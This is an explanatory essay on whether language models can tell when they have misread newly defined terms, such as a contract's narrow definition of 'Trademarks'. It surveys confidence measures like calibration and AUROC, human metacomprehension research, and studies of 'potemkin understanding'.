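# Can language models tell when they have misunderstood newly defined terms?

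## The question and the measures it needs

Contracts, technical manuals and mathematical papers often define their own terms. Sometimes the writer coins a word, but more often the writer gives an ordinary word a narrower or different meaning in one place and expects readers to apply that meaning in the rest of the document. People now use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer questions about such documents, and a model can misunderstand a defined term just as a person can. Anyone relying on the answer needs the model to apply the definition correctly or, when it does not, to be less confident.

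*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gives an example from a distribution agreement, a contract under which one firm sells another firm's goods. The agreement defines "Trademarks" as only the trademarks and trade names listed in the attached Exhibit A. A separate clause requires the distributor to notify the manufacturer of any unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Under that definition, the distributor need not report a third party trading under a confusingly similar name that is not on the list.

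A model that takes "trademarks" in its ordinary sense can argue coherently for the opposite conclusion. It can reason that trademarks are the names and signs by which buyers recognise a firm's goods, that a similar name threatens them, and that the clause exists to deal with such threats, so the distributor must report the name. Nothing in the reporting clause contradicts this argument. Only the first step, the definition of trademarks, is wrong, and a fluent answer may never state it. GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model, answered the question incorrectly when Wu and Xiao withheld the definition and correctly when they supplied it.

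The ordinary reading is also reasonable. A template agreement on Virksomhedsguiden, a Danish business-guidance site, defines "Trademarks" as all the marks, logos, brand names and slogans that the supplier uses with the products, "whether registered or unregistered". INTA, the International Trademark Association, says in a checklist for brand licences that a mark's owner will prefer a closed list. Both definitions are normal drafting, so a reader who sees only the reporting clause cannot tell which one governs it.

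A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those predictions, and they stay fixed once the model is in use (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). A model can therefore learn from a contract only through the prompt, the text it receives along with the question. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) called this in-context learning and reported that the model GPT-3 could use a new word in a sentence after seeing it defined once. But a model learns the ordinary meaning of "trademark" in training, and that meaning remains in the parameters whatever the prompt contains.

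### Kinds of newly defined term

"Trademarks" in the contract is a redefined common word, meaning a familiar word to which a text gives a new or narrower sense. Some redefinitions change a word more than others. The contract keeps the general idea of a trademark and changes only what it covers. In another of Wu and Xiao's examples, many gaming communities use "tank" for a player who absorbs hits to protect the group, which is fairly far from both the vehicle and the container. The most extreme redefinitions occur in experiments. For example, in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) told models that the Mandarin word for "programmer" means "apple" and then had them translate sentences containing it.

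Invented words have no earlier meaning to get in the way. *WinoDict* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) took puzzles in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to, replaced the key word in each with a plausible made-up one, and put a dictionary-style definition in the prompt. The models of the time did far worse than on the original puzzles. PaLM-540B, a large Google model, did worse still when existing words were given new definitions. Invented words have another advantage for studying confidence, because their strangeness is a warning if the definition is missing, whereas "Trademarks" looks like a word that needs no explaining.

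A text can also introduce a whole formalism, a system of definitions and rules that refer to one another, such as a new programming language or the legal code of a fictional country. A misreading can then spread, since later rules use the terms that earlier ones define. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 500 bodies of unfamiliar material, many of them rule systems of this sort, with 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Ten leading models of early 2026, since superseded, solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Rules in the style of legal regulations were among the easier material, with every model above 29%, while most models fell below 15% on mathematical formalisms. These figures understate what the models grasped, because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every one of its criteria, about 17 on average, and some of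 those concern completeness or format. *CL-bench* did not measure confidence.

### Absent definitions and misread ones

The model may answer the contract question wrongly because it never received the definition, or because it received the definition but failed to apply it. The user sees the same wrong answer in both cases.

Systems that answer questions about long documents commonly search for a few relevant passages and show the model only those. In Wu and Xiao's tests on contracts, only 29% to 44% of the retrieved sets included the needed definition. A model cannot recover a missing definition by reading carefully. At most, it could notice that the definition is missing, and the text may offer few clues. An experienced reader of contracts can infer from the capital letter in "Trademarks" that the term is defined somewhere, but not that the definition is narrow.

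Even with the definition in the prompt, a model can fall back on the term's ordinary meaning, or adopt the new meaning but misjudge which cases it covers. Dou and colleagues sorted failures along roughly these lines. Depending on the model, 55% to 66% of failed answers ignored relevant material and 60% to 66% misused it (one answer can do both). Models that solved more tasks tended to ignore material less often, but they misused it about as often as weaker models did. In the translation experiment, across nine models and all conditions, 75% of translations used the supplied meaning and 19% kept the familiar one. These percentages don't measure accuracy, because one of the prompts told the models to disregard the supplied meaning.

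How a model could use its confidence depends on whether the prompt includes the definition. If it does, a model with low confidence in its reading can reread the definition. When the definition is absent, low confidence is useful only if it leads the model to look elsewhere or ask.

### Grasp, confidence and action

Grasp here means the ability to apply a definition correctly to new cases, including borderline ones. Reciting the definition is not enough to show it. *KoNeoBench* (2026) tests how well models understand new Korean words, partly by having them write dictionary entries. Adding an example of the word in use improved the accuracy of the meaning most and changed the fluency of the entry relatively little, which suggests that models can write in the style of a dictionary without fully understanding the word.

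Correct answers on easy cases do not show that a model understands a term either. If the third party in the contract example had copied a name on the list, both the narrow and the broad reading would have required a report, and a model with the wrong reading would have scored a point. Only cases on which the readings disagree can distinguish them, but the official answers to those cases are also the most open to dispute. A trademark lawyer might argue that trading under a confusingly similar name amounts to unauthorised use of the listed one. Wu and Xiao had a model draft their answer keys, and describe them as proposed answers rather than expert judgements.

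Confidence is an estimate of how likely a particular answer is to be right. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from uncertainty, defined as how widely belief is spread over all the possible answers. A model's confidence may not match its grasp of a definition. It may apply the definition perfectly but report doubt, which wastes a little time, or misread the definition and report no doubt, so that nobody has a reason to check.

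How a model acts on its doubt is a separate question. Psychologists use "monitoring" to mean judging one's own understanding or performance, and "control" to mean acting on that judgement by rereading, asking or declining to answer. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) review the research on models in *Metacognition in LLMs* and describe monitoring and control as a loop in which the judgement guides the next action. They also find that the loop often fails, in that models may carry information that predicts their own failure and still not change what they do.

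Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured models' confidence separately from their decisions to act on it. They first gave four models multiple-choice questions of fact and recorded the confidence behind each answer. Then they asked the same questions again with an extra option to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted which questions a model would decline in the second, and OpenAI's GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%. In a later round, the researchers told the models how confident they had to be before answering. A one-point rise in confidence offset a 1.80-point rise in the required level for GPT-4o, but only a 0.66-point rise for Google's Gemma 3 27B, so two models with equal confidence may behave differently. The experiment shows that confidence can influence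 a model's behaviour, but because the questions tested recall of facts, it does not show whether misreading a definition lowers confidence.

A model's failure to ask for clarification is therefore weak evidence about whether it monitors its own understanding. Hu and colleagues report that models are three times less likely than people to seek clarification, and often assume a shared context that does not exist. A model that answers the trademark question without asking to see the definitions may have had no doubts, or may have had some and answered anyway.

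### Ways to read a model's confidence

For a multiple-choice question, the most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the option it picks. Free text is harder because many sentences can express the same answer, and the probability is split among them. Hu and colleagues point out that training a model on human preferences can also distort these probabilities. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe a way around the split in free-text probabilities. The model writes its answer, and the researcher then asks it in a second prompt whether that answer is true or false and measures the probability it assigns to "true".

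Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports when asked. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its own earlier answer and had it choose among ten grades running from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Measuring stated confidence requires no access to the model's probabilities, and the result resembles what an ordinary user would see. However, Steyvers and Peters conclude from earlier comparisons that answer probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better. The two measures are not interchangeable, since in the abstention experiment they correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4 and each helped predict when a model would abstain.

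A researcher can also ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it generates text, and count how often the answers agree. Disagreement is a good sign that the model is guessing. But this method can miss misreadings, because a model that starts from the wrong sense of a word each time may reach the same wrong answer each time. Wu and Xiao call this a stable error.

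All three methods concern an answer the model has already given. A researcher can instead ask the model beforehand how likely it is to succeed. Liu and colleagues cite work in which leading models predicted their own success better than chance, though familiarity with the task did not improve the predictions. This early judgement is particularly appealing for newly defined terms because the researcher can ask for it right after the model has read the definition, before any question has committed the model to a conclusion. It then resembles what psychologists call metacomprehension, readers' judgement of how well they have understood a text.

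Whichever method one uses, it helps to keep in mind what the number ought to include. Let r be the probability that the model has the right sense of the term, a the probability that its answer is right given that sense, and b the probability that its answer happens to be right given the wrong one. The chance of a correct answer is then

r × a + (1 − r) × b.

If r = 0.5, a = 0.95 and b = 0.1, the answer has a 52.5% chance of being right. A model that never considers a second meaning behaves as if r were 1 and would report 95%. That estimate would be far too high even if the model were excellent at judging its own reasoning from the meaning it adopted.

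### Calibration, discrimination and AUROC

A model's confidence can be judged in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely the level of confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, three quarters of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. Discrimination, which Steyvers and Peters call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its level.

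The simplest check on calibration is to subtract the share of right answers from the average confidence. A positive result means overconfidence. Because overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others, researchers more often report the expected calibration error. They group the answers by confidence, find the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, weighted by group size.

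The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means that every wrong answer is rated more doubtful than every right one, while ranking the answers at random would give 0.5 on average. A value below 0.5 means that the model tends to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

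Imagine three models that each answer ten questions and get six right.

| Model | Confidence | Average confidence minus share right | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all ten | 30 points | 30 points | 0.5 |
| B | 90% on the six right, 60% on the four wrong | 18 points | 30 points | 1 |
| C | 60% on all ten | 0 points | 0 points | 0.5 |

Model A is overconfident by 30 points. It gives every answer the same confidence, so all 24 pairings of a right answer with a wrong one are ties. Model B has an average confidence of 78%, which makes it overconfident by 18 points, but it ranks all 24 pairs correctly. Its expected calibration error is still 30 points, the same as A's, because it is underconfident by 10 points on the six answers it gets right and overconfident by 60 points on the four it gets wrong. Model C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores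 don't indicate which four answers are wrong.

Someone who wants to catch misreadings should choose B, because checking only its answers below 75% confidence finds all four mistakes without checking the other six answers. With A or C, no policy is better than checking everything or checking at random. B's confidence levels are off, but they are easy to correct with a set of questions whose answers are known. Its 90% can then be read as near certainty and its 60% as a probable error. Kumaran and colleagues made a similar correction to GPT-4o, rescaling its answer probabilities on 1,000 separate questions until the expected calibration error was under 5 points. A correction that keeps the confidence values in the same order does not change the AUROC, so it could turn model A into model C but not into model B.

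Calibration still matters because B's 60% would mislead a user who took it literally, and a rule to abstain below 50% would not prevent any of the four mistakes. Real models fall between these extremes. Steyvers and Peters show that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, was overconfident on multiple-choice questions and had an AUROC of 0.778.

However, a model can have a respectable AUROC even if its confidence doesn't distinguish misreadings from right answers. Suppose a model gives ten right answers at 90% confidence, five answers with arithmetic slips at 50%, and five answers that rest on a misread term at 90%. Its overall AUROC is 0.75 because it is less confident in every arithmetic slip than in any right answer. If only the misreadings are compared with the right answers, its AUROC is 0.5, since its confidence is the same for both. A test of whether models can tell when they have misunderstood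 a definition therefore has to separate misreadings from other mistakes before computing the score.

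## How well people judge their own understanding of new material

For decades, psychologists have studied how well readers judge their own understanding. They usually give people unfamiliar texts, ask them to rate how well they understood each one, and compare the ratings with test scores. These experiments measure both understanding and confidence in the same readers, while few studies of language models measure both in the same model. Most of the experiments with readers use short passages, though, and only a handful concern single words or definitions.

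### The illusion of knowing

In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) planted contradictions in texts and checked whether readers who missed them still felt they had understood. In a pilot, 24 students read a 1,600-word introduction to a problem in visual perception, in which a late passage contradicted what the text had implied earlier. 92% were fairly or very certain they understood the passage. In a second pilot, the researchers warned readers that some versions of the text were hard to follow, and 95% were still confident. When interviewed, none of them said they had noticed the contradiction.

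In the main experiment, the researchers told 94 students that the texts might contain contradictions and asked them to find any. The contradictory sentences were next to each other at the end of the text. One passage described erratic changes in voters' opinions and then offered an explanation for "this stability". The researchers counted an illusion of knowing when a student missed the contradiction but rated their own understanding 3 or 4 on a four-point scale. This happened in 6% of cases when the text was one paragraph and the wording treated the false information as already established, as "this stability" does. It happened in 51% of cases when the text had three paragraphs and presented the false information as new.

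The students were somewhat more confident when they had found a contradiction than when they had missed one. Across all conditions, they gave a high rating in 97 of the 122 cases where they found it (80%) and in 45 of the 66 where they missed it (68%). But a teacher who relied on the ratings would have overlooked most of the failures.

Glenberg and colleagues suggested that readers assume they understand a text until something, such as an unfamiliar technical term, alerts them to a problem. If they are right, an invented word should lower a reader's confidence more than a redefined common word such as "Trademarks" does. Their experiment did not test this because it used contradictions rather than new terms.

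### The standard experiment

In the mid-1980s psychologists settled on a method for measuring how well readers can tell what they have understood from what they haven't. Participants read several texts, rate their comprehension of each, and take a test on each one. *Inexpert calibration of comprehension* (Glenberg and Epstein, 1987) describes the first results. In Glenberg and Epstein's own three experiments of 1985, students read 15 short texts, and their confidence did not correlate significantly with their test performance. In 1984 Maki and Berry had students read a chapter of a psychology textbook. The students' ratings weakly predicted their test results on the first half of the chapter and had essentially no relation to their results on the second.

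Glenberg and Epstein's 1987 experiment measured students' confidence both before and after each answer. The 70 students had varying amounts of training in music theory and physics. Over two days, each student read 32 one-paragraph texts, half on each subject, and each text explained one central principle. After the day's reading, the students rated from 1 to 6 how confident they were that they could judge an inference from the principle. They then judged one as true or false and rated their confidence in that answer. This tested understanding, because reciting the principle would not have been enough to answer correctly. The students got 72% of the music questions and 79% of the physics questions right, where guessing would give 50%.

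### Gamma and its relation to AUROC

Researchers usually score such ratings with the Goodman-Kruskal gamma. For one reader, they take every pair of texts that differ in both confidence and test result. A pair is concordant if the text with the higher rating also has the better result, and discordant if it has the worse one. If there are C concordant pairs and D discordant pairs, then

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D).

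Gamma ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means that confidence has no relation to performance. Suppose a reader rates their confidence on four texts as 5, 4, 3 and 2, and answers correctly on only the first and third. There are four ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher rating in three of these pairs (concordant) and the lower rating in one (discordant), so gamma is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

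AUROC uses the same comparisons. When every result is simply right or wrong and no two ratings in a pair are equal, AUROC is the share of pairs that are concordant, C / (C + D). Gamma is that share minus the discordant share, which makes it 2 × AUROC − 1. Therefore

AUROC = (gamma + 1) / 2.

The reader in the example has an AUROC of 0.75. *Improving students metacomprehension accuracy*, a review chapter, reports an average accuracy of around 0.27 for readers who get no special instructions or exercises. Treated as a gamma, that converts to an AUROC of 0.635, which means such readers would rate a text they understood above one they didn't about 63 times in 100.

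Ties make this conversion inaccurate because gamma leaves them out, while AUROC counts each as half. If half of the pairs are tied on confidence, a gamma of 0.27 corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.57. If a reader gives every text the same rating, gamma can't be calculated at all, but AUROC is 0.5. This problem is common. *Blocked Presentation Leads Participants to Overutilize Domain Familiarity as a Cue* (Serra and Shanks, 2023) mentions an earlier experiment on ten topics in which researchers could calculate gamma on every topic for only 10 of the 50 participants.

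The timing of confidence ratings matters even more when comparing people with models. In Glenberg and Epstein's experiment, the ratings students gave before seeing a question had average gammas of 0.06 for music and 0.02 for physics, neither reliably different from zero. Their ratings after answering had gammas of 0.42 and 0.36. (The paper calls both results "calibration", but gamma measures discrimination.) Most measures of a model's confidence also come after the answer, so the AUROC of 0.778 that Steyvers and Peters reported for GPT-3.5 should be compared with the students' second set of ratings, which convert to an AUROC of roughly 0.7, rather than with the usual human average of 0.635.

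Even that comparison is approximate. The human figures average many people's separate rankings of a few texts each, whereas a model's AUROC often comes from one ranking of hundreds of questions. The questions also differ in difficulty, and discrimination is easier for anybody when a set mixes very easy questions with very hard ones. Most importantly, people in these experiments normally work from memory, while a model can have the text in its prompt as it answers.

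### Typical accuracy

Later experiments have mostly found that readers judge their own comprehension with only slight accuracy. Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020), in *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?*, combined 94 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 between readers' ratings and their test results (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.26). This average mixes gammas with ordinary correlation coefficients, so the equivalent AUROC, 0.62, is approximate. Accuracy varied with readers' education level, when they made the judgement and the question format.

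*Mind the Gap Between Comprehension and Metacomprehension* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) is a larger meta-analysis, covering 115 studies and more than 15,000 learners. *Judgments of Learning Following Retrieval Practice Produce Minimal Reactivity Effect* describes the accuracy it found as "only barely better" than a coin toss. That slightly understates the accuracy if the average is near the one Prinz and colleagues found, since 62 correct rankings in 100 is clearly better than 50. But 62 is still far too low for readers to rely on their feeling of having understood.

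*Metacomprehension*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, argues that the most common research procedure may make people less accurate at judging their own understanding, and reports that they can do much better under a different one. In two experiments described in *Conceptual overlap among texts impedes comprehension monitoring* (2023), readers judged their understanding with typical accuracy when the texts covered distinct concepts, but significantly less accurately when the concepts overlapped. The defined terms in a contract or a mathematical paper usually overlap a great deal, so readers may find it especially hard to tell which ones they have misunderstood.

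People can also remain overconfident when they rate their answers rather than their understanding of a text. In *How sure am I?* (Zagato, Pizzigallo and colleagues, 2026), 407 Italian pupils rated their confidence after each question about a story and an explanatory text. The primary-school pupils overestimated their performance on the explanatory text and on questions that required inference. Of the study's materials, these are the most similar to applying an unfamiliar definition.

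### Inferring understanding from cues

The main explanation for these results is that people cannot inspect their own understanding directly. They infer it from cues, such as how smoothly they read, how much they can recall and how familiar the subject seems. The National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) describes the feeling of comprehension as an inference that can be as convincing when it is wrong as when it is right. The accuracy of people's ratings therefore depends on how closely the cues they use track their understanding.

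Ease of recall is normally a fair cue to correctness because most of what comes to mind easily is correct. But something incorrect that comes to mind just as easily produces the same confidence. This probably happens when a familiar word is given a new definition, since readers have used the ordinary meaning for years and have seen the new one once.

Glenberg and Epstein found strong evidence that their students relied on familiarity. They replaced each student's ratings with two numbers, one for all the music texts and one for all the physics texts, calculated from how many music and physics courses the student had taken. Over all 32 texts, the students' real ratings had a gamma of 0.20 and the calculated ones had a gamma of 0.22. The calculated ratings predicted the results just as well without any information about what a student had understood from a particular text. Students seem to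 have known little more than which subject they were better at.

This would also explain why training did not help. The researchers' statistical model predicted a gamma of 0.32 on the physics texts for a student with no physics courses, but only 0.02 for a student with the average number, about two and a half. Perhaps novices had to consider the text itself, while students with some background relied on their general sense of being good at physics. *Enhancing Calibration of Comprehension* (Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues, 1987) reports three further experiments and similarly concludes that readers probably assess their familiarity with the subject instead of what they have learned from the text.

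Later work supports the idea that familiarity raises confidence more firmly than the idea that expertise harms self-judgment. Serra and Shanks had college students rank ten subjects by how much they knew about them, study facts from each and predict how well they would remember them. The students were most overconfident about the subjects they knew best, and warning them about this tendency made no difference. However, knowing a subject better did not affect how well they could tell which of its facts they would remember, and earlier studies disagree on this point. A meta-analysis in *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, covering 2,406 people, found that better learners were slightly worse at judging what they had learned. Both studies concern memory rather than understanding, but they suggest that being good at a task and knowing when one has failed at it are separate skills. A language model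 that applies definitions more accurately is therefore not necessarily better at detecting its own misreadings.

### Keywords and summaries after a delay

If poor cues cause poor judgements, giving readers a better cue should help. In the best-known attempt, Thiede and his colleagues had people read all the texts, write a few keywords for each from memory, and then rate their comprehension. *Teachers’ monitoring of students’ text comprehension* (Engelen, Camp and colleagues, 2018) reports that this raised gamma in adults from 0.27 to about 0.70. Writing summaries after a delay raised it from 0.28 to 0.60 in one experiment with college students and from 0.21 to 0.64 in another.

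The delay matters because different parts of a memory fade at different speeds. Just after reading, people still remember much of the wording, so they can list keywords easily whether or not they followed the argument. A little later, they have forgotten most of the wording, but their understanding of how the ideas fit together tends to last. How easily they can write keywords then depends on the kind of knowledge a comprehension test requires. Waiting without writing keywords is not enough. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval*, even found that 70 Chinese students judged their comprehension more accurately without an interval than with one.

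Other results have been weaker than the early ones. Sixth-graders in an earlier study had reached a gamma of about 0.40 after writing keywords. Engelen and colleagues used the same six texts and tests with 255 sixth-graders and found an average of 0.10, with no reliable difference between those who wrote keywords, those who wrote summaries and those who did neither. Each test had only five questions, and a pupil's answers to them were only loosely related to one another, so noise in the scores may have hidden a modest benefit. Children may also find it harder than adults to write a useful summary. Across trials of these and similar exercises, including rereading and drawing concept maps, the average correlation was 0.14 without the exercise and 0.41 with it. The tests in those trials required inference or application, so the low correlation without an exercise is particularly relevant to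 how well people judge their own understanding.

The table converts the main results to AUROC. The conversion is exact only for right-or-wrong results without ties. The figures for keywords and summaries are approximate because each test had several questions.

| Readers and judgement | Gamma | Corresponding AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Students before seeing the question: music, physics | 0.06, 0.02 | 0.53, 0.51 |
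| The same students after answering: music, physics | 0.42, 0.36 | 0.71, 0.68 |
| Adults without and with delayed keywords | 0.27, 0.70 | 0.64, 0.85 |
| College students without and with delayed summaries, first experiment | 0.28, 0.60 | 0.64, 0.80 |
| College students without and with delayed summaries, second experiment | 0.21, 0.64 | 0.61, 0.82 |
| Sixth-graders, all conditions together | 0.10 | 0.55 |

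People can also get a better cue by trying to answer a question. In their meta-analysis, Yang and colleagues found that taking a practice test first made comprehension ratings substantially more accurate. One question may be too few, though. In the 1987 experiment, students who had just judged one inference predicted their success on a second inference from the same principle no better than before, with gammas again of 0.06 and 0.02. Glenberg and Epstein had found an improvement in their 1985 experiment but could not reproduce it.

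### Definitions and word meanings

Fewer experiments have asked people to judge their understanding of a single new term. In one, 133 undergraduates read short passages containing four rare words, wrote down what they thought each word meant, and described how they had worked it out. Some paid more attention to the sentences around the word and others to the situation the passage described, and these differences were related to how accurately they interpreted the words and how they assessed their own comprehension. Their answers to a general questionnaire about their reading habits did not predict their accuracy. These results do not show whether readers felt more doubtful about the words they had misinterpreted.

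*Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts* (Hausman and Kubik, 2023) studied judgements about defined terms more directly. Its 210 participants read a five-part text about minerals, which explained terms such as "crystalline solid". Some then rated their confidence about 12 terms on a scale from 0 to 100, without the text in front of them. The researchers expected the rating task to make people search their memory and so learn the definitions better, but it did not improve results on a later test. The researchers suggest that participants may have checked only whether a term seemed familiar, without trying to recall what it meant. The test asked people to restate definitions from the text, so it measured memory more than understanding.

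People also misjudge how well they have recalled a definition. The psychologists Katherine Rawson and John Dunlosky had students read short texts that defined key terms, write out the definitions from memory and mark their own answers. The students often gave themselves credit for wrong answers. Showing them the correct definition while they marked reduced this overconfidence but did not remove it. In later work with Amanda Zamary, students made up their own examples of concepts they had just learned and judged how good the examples were. They judged these poorly too, and feedback did not help. Making up an example tests understanding more directly than reciting a definition does, because it requires deciding what the definition covers.

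The students who marked their answers against the correct definition are probably the closest human parallel to a model with a definition in its prompt. They no longer had to remember the wording, and their remaining mistakes came from failing to notice that their answers differed from the definition. A model that has read "Trademarks" too broadly could make the same mistake by rereading the contract's definition and wrongly judging that its answer matches.

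In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth". People in their study rated how well they understood familiar devices such as zips, then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how each one works. Afterwards, they lowered their ratings. The effect was weaker for knowledge of facts and procedures, perhaps because people can easily tell whether they know a capital city or a recipe, but can mistake a vague idea of a mechanism for a complete one.

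Keil and Jonathan Kominsky extended the idea to word meanings in 2014. They asked children and adults how many differences they could name between the meanings of two similar words, then had them list the differences. Both groups overestimated how many they knew, young children most of all. Kominsky and Keil argue that people rely on experts and dictionaries to fix exactly what a word refers to, and mistake that outside knowledge for their own. For example, someone can talk about elms and beeches for years without being able to tell the trees apart. Judging borderline cases requires knowing exactly what a word refers to, and a term's new definition often differs from its ordinary meaning only in those cases.

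Having to explain something does not always make people judge their understanding of it accurately. *Does increasing social presence enhance the effectiveness of writing explanations?* reports an experiment in which students either recalled what they had studied or explained it in writing, in a chat or aloud. All four groups still overestimated their understanding afterwards, by between half and nearly nine tenths of a standard deviation. A fluent explanation can itself be a misleading sign of understanding, and language models produce fluent explanations very easily.

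### Which cues a language model could share

A model could base its confidence on familiarity, much as people do. Common words and popular subjects appear far more often in its training data than rare ones, so its confidence would be high for "trademark" and low for an invented word. A model's closest equivalent to ease of reading is the probability it gives to each word of the text. A definition that departs from the ordinary meaning may contain words to which the model gave a low probability. These low probabilities could act as a warning, but only if the model uses them when it later judges its understanding.

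Other human cues have no close counterpart in language models. People notice when an answer comes slowly, whereas a standard language model does about the same amount of computation for each word it produces. If the model writes out its reasoning first, hesitations and false starts in that text could serve as a similar cue. People also remember how they have done in the past, such as doing badly in physics exams. A model has no such record unless its training or prompt provides one.

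The benefit of delayed keywords is especially hard to reproduce in language models. It depends on people forgetting the wording of a text sooner than its meaning, but a definition in a prompt stays there verbatim. A model can produce excellent keywords by copying, so the ease of producing them doesn't indicate how well it understands the definition. To create a comparable test, a researcher would have to remove the definition and have the model work from what it had written about the term.

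Researchers can, however, apply the calculation with course numbers to models almost unchanged. They could predict a model's confidence from facts anyone can observe, such as how common the term is, how long its definition is and what subject it belongs to. If these predictions identify the model's misreadings as accurately as its own confidence does, then its confidence adds nothing to what an outsider could guess without seeing how the model interpreted the definition.

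## Testing whether a model has understood a definition

To test whether a model's confidence drops when it misreads a definition, a researcher first needs a reliable way to tell when it has misread one. A good explanation of the term is weak evidence that the model has understood it, although asking for one is the obvious test. The main experiments on this question measured understanding but did not record how confident the models were.

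### Why a correct restatement proves little

A model can restate a definition in its prompt by copying it. For an established term, such as "haiku", it can also reproduce one of the many good definitions in its training data. It can do either without working out which cases the definition covers.

Teachers nevertheless accept a good definition as a sign that a student has understood, and they are usually right. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain formally why this works for people and can fail for models. They treat a concept as a set of rules for sorting things. Let X be the set of all pieces of text relevant to the concept, such as possible definitions of a haiku and poems that might be haikus. An interpretation of the concept is a function

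f: X → {0, 1},

which gives 1 to every text it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. Nobody can check whether a student's f matches f\* on the whole of X, because X contains far too many poems.

Exams avoid this problem because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. A student who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake. Let F<sub>h</sub> be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions such that if f is in F<sub>h</sub> and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*. A person who answers every question in S correctly must therefore have understood the concept.

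That guarantee covers only interpretations in F<sub>h</sub>. Let F<sub>l</sub> be the set of interpretations that language models might hold. If F<sub>l</sub> includes interpretations that no person would hold, a model can answer every question in S correctly and still have the wrong f. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the façades known as Potemkin villages. A potemkin is any x on which such a model's f differs from f\*. Keystone questions written for people are valid for models if every interpretation in F<sub>l</sub> is also in F<sub>h</sub>.

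### Defining familiar concepts and using them

To find out how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues used each concept's definition as its keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The researchers marked the 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2% correct.

They then gave the models three kinds of task. In classification, a model had to classify examples as instances of the concept or not. Some of the poems came from recent competitions, economics students wrote the game-theory examples, and behavioural scientists labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum for signs of psychological biases. In generation, the model had to produce an instance that met certain constraints, such as a game in which a particular player has a strictly dominant strategy. In editing,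 it had to change or complete an example, for instance by supplying the missing part of a haiku.

The potemkin rate is the share of questions a model got wrong about concepts it had defined correctly. For classification, the researchers doubled this share, so someone who guesses on the yes-or-no questions and gets half of them wrong has a rate of 1. The overall classification rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models got about 27.5% of the answers wrong. The other two rates were not doubled.

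| Task | Reported rate | Wrong answers | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | 27.5% | 23.5% to 33% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% | 23% to 62% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% | 29% to 52% |

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it correctly answered that the word did not rhyme.

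One objection that Mancoridis and colleagues discuss is that a definition alone may be too weak a test of understanding. A teacher, for example, might want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before believing that the student understands it. They therefore simulated a stricter test, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly, and found that passing it made later success only modestly more likely. But success required correct answers to ten further questions, which is a high standard. A model that was right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would meet it for only about 35% of concepts.

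The other objection is that people might fail these tasks too. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. Scores from people on the same questions would have been more convincing, particularly since the theory depends on a claim about what people can do. Some of the labels are also open to dispute. Two careful readers could disagree about whether a Reddit post shows the sunk cost fallacy, though probably not about the number of syllables in a haiku.

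Most of the seven models date from 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. The concepts were also familiar, and the models defined them from memory instead of reading a definition in the prompt. But the same model could define a concept well and use it badly, which matters for newly defined terms. There is no obvious reason why a term being new would prevent this, and copying a definition from the prompt is even easier than recalling one.

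### Models judging their own answers

A model that misapplies a concept may have a wrong but consistent idea of it, or may use it inconsistently. Mancoridis and colleagues tested this by asking each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asking it in a separate query whether what it had written was an instance. They doubled the share of mismatches, as before, and called the result incoherence. Incoherence averaged 0.22 across nine models, which means that about 11% of the answers to the second query didn't match what the model had been asked to produce. The share was about 1.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini and about 32% for GPT-4o.

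Incoherence suggests that a model has a poor grasp of a definition, but a model can also be coherent while misunderstanding it. For example, a model that always took "Trademarks" in the ordinary sense, rather than the defined one, would produce examples that fit the ordinary sense and then approve them all.

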